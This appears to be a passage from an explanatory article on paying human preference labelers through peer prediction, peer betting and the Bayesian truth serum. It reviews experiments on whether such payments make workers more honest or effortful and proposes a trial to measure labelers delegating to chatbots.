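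In the example where the model is right 80% of the time and people are right 75% of the time, the second person chooses A on 65% of the items where the model chose A. That figure rises to 71% if the first person also chose A and falls to 54% if the first person chose B. The requester would need about 260 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the first person's label made no difference in a much larger sample, the requester could reasonably stop buying human labels for that task, unless it needed them for their authority or to learn about individual tastes.

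To separate individual taste from indecision, the requester should ask the same people again some weeks later.

| Does the person give the same answer later? | Does the answer help to predict other people's? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | Yes | A shared human judgment that the models miss |
| Usually | No | A personal taste, or an opinion that the models already predict |
| About as often as chance | No | No settled preference |

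Supervision is essential, because two labelers who secretly used the same chatbot could agree for that reason alone. The models also need to predict people's judgments well. Liu and colleagues report that Skywork's reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with people on 81.2% of held-out comparisons, while a version with 1.7 billion agreed on 71.0%. A human label could add much to the smaller model's prediction but little to the larger one's, so the requester should repeat the measurement when a better model becomes available.

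## Whether such payments change what workers do

A requester who finds a surplus in human labels still has to get labelers to supply it. Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum are meant to do this through pay, but their proofs assume that people work out which answers pay best and expect everyone else to be honest. Researchers have tested both ideas on participants, mostly on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, with mixed results.

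### A game in which lying paid

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) presents peer prediction as a Halloween game. Players take the role of children who visit one of two equally likely houses. M&M's make up 20% of the candy at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest is gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one piece and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child according to what the others claimed. The candy represents a labeler's signal, and the claim represents a label.

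Nearly 2,000 people played on Mechanical Turk. In four versions of the game, the same three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk but could see how many of the others had claimed each kind of candy in earlier rounds. Everyone earned $1 plus their average payment per round. The payment rules generalised Miller and colleagues' method, so honesty was always an equilibrium. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round.

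| Payment rule | Pay per round if everyone is honest | Pay per round for coordinating on fixed answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on "M&M's" pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 if all say "M&M's" | All said "M&M's" in about 46% of games by the end, and all were honest in about 5% |
| Three players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 if all say the same | All said "gummy bears" in 36% of games, and all were honest in under 4% |
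| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players and $0.90 for the fourth | Under 5% of games settled on such a split, and none on honesty |
| Four players, unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 if all say the same | Under 2% of games became unanimous, and none settled on honesty |
| Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | Not applicable | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

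A game counts as honest only if every player is honest, so the share of honest games makes the rules look worse than they were. Even so, only 15 to 20% of individual players were honest throughout in the three versions for which the paper gives this figure. Removing the reward for unanimity stopped players from coordinating but didn't make them honest. In the version where unanimity paid $0.15, players still earned an average of $0.57 a round, slightly more than they would have earned by being honest.

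The comparison with flat pay puts peer prediction at a disadvantage. Honesty took no effort in this game because the candy was on the screen, so payment had little room to make people more honest. The instructions also stressed that any claim was acceptable, and the people on flat pay never saw anyone else's claims. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may work better when answering honestly takes much more effort than answering strategically, as it does in preference labeling.

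The game doesn't directly test correlated agreement, which would have paid nothing for always saying "M&M's". It does show how quickly people can find a profitable pattern that carries no information, since a typical game lasted five minutes. Copying a shared chatbot is another such pattern under ordinary correlated agreement.

### Bets that made people work harder

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested a rule simple enough to explain to participants. The requester announces what share of people it expects to answer "yes". Everyone who answers "yes" earns the actual share minus the expected share, and everyone who answers "no" earns the expected share minus the actual share. If the requester expected 60% and 82% say "yes", each person who said "yes" earns 22p and each person who said "no" loses 22p. As with the truth serum, people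 who have had an experience expect it to be more common, so they expect to profit from reporting it.

In May 2020, 210 students on Prolific guessed which of two boxes of coloured balls a virtual coin flip had selected. Before each of ten guesses, they could count the zeros in a grid of digits to see one ball from the selected box. One group received a flat £3.25. Another gained 20p for each right guess and lost 20p for each wrong one, and a third bet on the other participants' guesses for similar stakes.

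Peer betting made people 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than flat pay did (95% confidence interval about 4 to 27 points). Pay for accuracy raised the rate by 23 points. People who had seen a ball usually chose the box it pointed to regardless of how they were paid, so the bets changed how much work people did more than how honestly they reported what they saw.

This is good evidence that payments based on other people's answers can increase effort. But anyone who skipped the counting had to guess alone, with no shared chatbot to copy. Suppose past comparisons split evenly between A and B, and 95% of labelers copy a chatbot that picks A. Each copier earns 45p. If everyone were honest and 75% preferred A, the average labeler would earn only 12.5p. The rule cancels all bets when the answers are unanimous, but a few dissenters are enough to prevent that.

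The team also ran a survey with no answer key. In October and November 2020, 642 students in the UK said whether they had been in each of eight situations that broke Covid guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. Some received flat pay, some received flat pay and saw how many people had said "true" the week before, and some bet against those earlier figures.

The share of participants who admitted to being in a situation "at least once" was about 10 percentage points higher with betting than with flat pay in the first week, and 8 or 9 points higher in the second. Showing participants the earlier figures without betting had no effect. Betting had no effect when the statements said "at least twice", perhaps because repeated lapses are harder to blame on other people. Some of the extra admissions may have been bets that the rate would rise rather than honest answers, since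 nobody could check what participants had done.

### Favourable results for the truth serum

The best-known application of the Bayesian truth serum concerns misconduct. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) anonymously surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists. Those who had an incentive to be honest admitted to more questionable practices, and the difference was larger for practices that respondents thought harder to defend. One would expect this pattern if the incentive overcame embarrassment, but no one could verify the admissions.

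In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names, scientific terms and other items they recognised. A third of the items were invented, and the Bayesian truth serum's scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise those.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, used chance events whose overall distribution is known. They asked 3,854 Americans on Mechanical Turk to toss a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. They also told about half of the participants that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top third would receive $0.50, ten times the most anyone could earn from heads. The share of reported tails was 43% without the serum and 47% with it, so the serum closed a little over half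 of the gap to the expected 50%.

In a similar experiment, about 3,000 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The serum again moved the reports closer to what honest reporting would produce, although people still reported too many high numbers. Raising pay without the serum didn't improve honesty in either experiment. Google funded the research, and one of its employees was a co-author.

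### Two tests that went against it

Later researchers tested the serum in registered reports, studies whose design reviewers approve before anyone collects the data. This makes it harder to publish only the favourable results. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to replicate an earlier study by Schoenegger, in which the serum had changed people's answers to four of seven questions on subjects such as torture and determinism. They randomly assigned 706 people on Prolific to four groups:

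- a flat £1.15, with predictions of others' answers only at the end
- the same, plus £1 for the third of participants with the best "quality scores"
- the flat payment, with a prediction alongside each answer
- the full serum, with predictions, a message about honesty and £1 for the top third

The serum group didn't differ significantly from the flat-pay group on any of the seven questions, although the difference on one question missed the significance threshold by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Other comparisons showed scattered differences. For example, making predictions alongside the answers shifted responses to one question. These differences disappeared under another standard test, so they are weak evidence. The study could have missed small effects, and the researchers don't rule out that the serum works on other questions. Participants also had little reason to lie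 about determinism.

In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) chose questions that people might well answer dishonestly. They asked 877 people on Prolific how far they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". Everyone received £1, and in two of the three groups, people could earn up to £1 more depending on their Bayesian truth serum scores. One of these two groups received the bonus for the first half of the survey before starting the second, to build trust in the method.

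The researchers predicted that the serum would make people admit to more unpopular opinions, but people admitted to fewer. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged 25.0 with flat pay, 23.1 with the serum and 22.9 with the serum and early bonus. People who knew that an algorithm was judging them may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Or the researchers may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing, so less agreement could mean more honesty. The favourable result with psychologists depends on a similar assumption, that more admissions mean more honesty.

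### The formula or the announcement

In most of these trials, participants didn't learn how the serum worked. Frank and colleagues told their participants that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that a high score would earn a bonus. They kept the formula secret in case people exploited it. A participant who believed this had a reason to be honest whatever the formula rewarded.

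In the coin experiment, the improvement probably came from the announcement rather than the formula. The serum relies on each person's answer being evidence about other people's answers, but one participant's coin flip is no evidence about anyone else's. In an honest crowd that predicts half heads and half tails, both answers score ln(0.5 / 0.5), or zero, so the formula gave nobody a reason to report tails honestly. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may explain the results when participants can't see the scores, and that the threat of "an angry god" might work as well.

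They also tested a version that displayed the current score next to each possible answer. With dice, this was not significantly better than the announcement alone. It had a clearer effect when about 1,900 people named their own price, from $0.10 to $1, for completing a quiz. Fewer people asked for $1 when they saw the scores, and more asked for $0.80. But people who can see which answer scores best, including labelers, can choose it without considering whether it is true.

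The best evidence that the payment formula affects answers comes from the experiments with invented items. Schoenegger and Verheyen report that in one version, Weaver and Prelec neither explained the payments nor asked for honesty, and the incentive still worked, though with only 27 participants. Neville and Williams report that people in Weaver and Prelec's research became more truthful once they had feedback on their earnings. By contrast, a 2011 experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen appears to have tested mainly the wording, since Gao, Mao and colleagues report that it used a description of the serum to frame one of several financial incentives.

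The distinction matters more for labelers than for survey participants, because a labeling contract can last for weeks. An announcement may deter copying at first, but labelers who are paid regularly can learn whether copying lowers their pay. People became more truthful with experience in Weaver and Prelec's research, where false claims lost them money, and less truthful in the Halloween game, where false claims earned them money. A rule that pays well for copying would therefore probably do more harm the longer labelers worked under it.

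Explaining the formula has its own risks. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) studied a different scoring rule, designed to make people report probabilities honestly. When participants received clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports were wrong and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth, apparently because people misjudged what the rule rewarded. Peer betting avoids part of this problem because a labeler can calculate a bet's payoff with one subtraction. Even the Halloween game, though far simpler than correlated agreement, needed an 11-page tutorial, and about a fifth of the people who took the quiz afterwards never passed it.

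### Good incentives and unfair rankings

A payment rule can reward effort on average and still pay individual labelers unfairly. Suppose labels A and B are equally common, one honest labeler is right on 80% of items and another on 70%, and their peers are right on 75%. Under ordinary correlated agreement, the better labeler averages 0.15 per item and the other 0.10. Someone who clicks at random averages zero, so the rule does reward effort on average.

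But the scores are noisy. After 100 items, the better labeler would have the higher total only about 69% of the time. If the requester knew the right answers to those 100 items, counting correct labels would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. Ten known answers would rank them about as reliably as 100 peer scores do. The requester can compare peer prediction rules by working out how many checked items it would need to match each one.

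The number of items needed depends on how the requester uses the scores. Small payments spread over thousands of labels average out much of the luck. Dismissing the labelers with the lowest scores after one day's work would remove many careful people. A requester might reasonably pay by peer prediction but use checked items to decide whom to keep.

The truth-serum trials paid a bonus to the top-scoring third or half of participants. This rule is easy to explain, but it changes the incentive, because the proofs concern a participant's average score, not their rank. Suppose a score of 0.5 is enough for the bonus. A participant whose honest answer always scores 0.1 never gets it, while one who gives an answer that has a 40% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores −1 gets it 40% of the time, despite a lower average score. Adding up scores over many questions reduces the appeal of such gambles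 but doesn't eliminate it.

Another difficulty is that scores can be negative, and few labelers would accept a job in which careful work might cost them money. Baillon and colleagues gave participants a starting sum large enough to absorb likely losses, and the lowest total payment in the Covid survey was £1.18, compared with £1.75 for flat pay. A requester using correlated agreement could add one point per item, which makes every payment zero or more. But an honest labeler who averages 0.125 points per item would then earn 1.125, and someone clicking at random would earn 1, so nearly 90% of the honest labeler's pay would not depend on effort.

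These difficulties help explain why use has lagged behind theory. Baillon and colleagues write that surveys had never used the older peer prediction rules, which rely on complicated scoring formulas. Researchers have used the truth serum more widely. Schoenegger and Verheyen list applications in marketing, criminology and economics, as well as the survey of psychologists. One-off surveys like these give a labeling company little idea of how its own workers would respond over several weeks.

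### A trial with labelers who can delegate

Most of these experiments predate ChatGPT. Neville and Williams ran theirs more recently, but they compared answers and completion times, not chatbot use. To learn whether payment reduces delegation, a requester would need to give labelers real preference comparisons, let them work on their own computers and vary how it pays them.

An experiment should compare flat pay, golden questions, ordinary correlated agreement, conditioned correlated agreement and the truth serum, all with the same average pay. The requester should randomly assign each crowd to a single rule, because under peer prediction a copier's earnings depend on how many peers also copy. Detecting a drop from 20% to 10% in the share of labelers who delegate would take about 200 people per rule if they behaved independently, and more in practice because people in the same crowd affect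 one another's pay.

Telling workers that their honesty is scored may itself reduce delegation, so its effect needs a separate test. The requester could tell half of the crowds under each scoring rule that it scores honesty, and tell the other half only how to do the task. It could truthfully give the same message to some crowds on flat pay if it calculated their scores without basing pay on them. If the message reduced delegation as much with flat pay as with the scoring rules, the requester could use flat pay instead.

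The trial also needs a measure of delegation that doesn't depend on the payment scores, because relying on those scores would assume what is being tested. Participants could agree to donate their chat histories afterwards, as in Sehgal and colleagues' study, for a fee that doesn't depend on what the histories contain. Some delegators would refuse, so the requester should also compare refusal rates between the rules.

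The requester could measure copying more directly by giving labelers a chatbot for checking facts and telling them to choose between the answers themselves. For each comparison, the chatbot would recommend A to a random half of the labelers who asked it which answer to choose, and B to the other half. If 70% of the first half chose A and only 40% of the second half did, the recommendation determined about 30% of their labels. This would distinguish labelers who copied the chatbot from those who already preferred the same answer, but it would miss people who consulted a different chatbot on their phones.

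The trial should run for several weeks and show labelers what they have earned, so that they can find any profitable shortcut. A final batch labeled under supervision would show how the same people judge without a language model. The requester could then check whether a payment rule that reduced copying also brought the unsupervised labels closer to these judgments, or merely replaced copied labels with careless ones.
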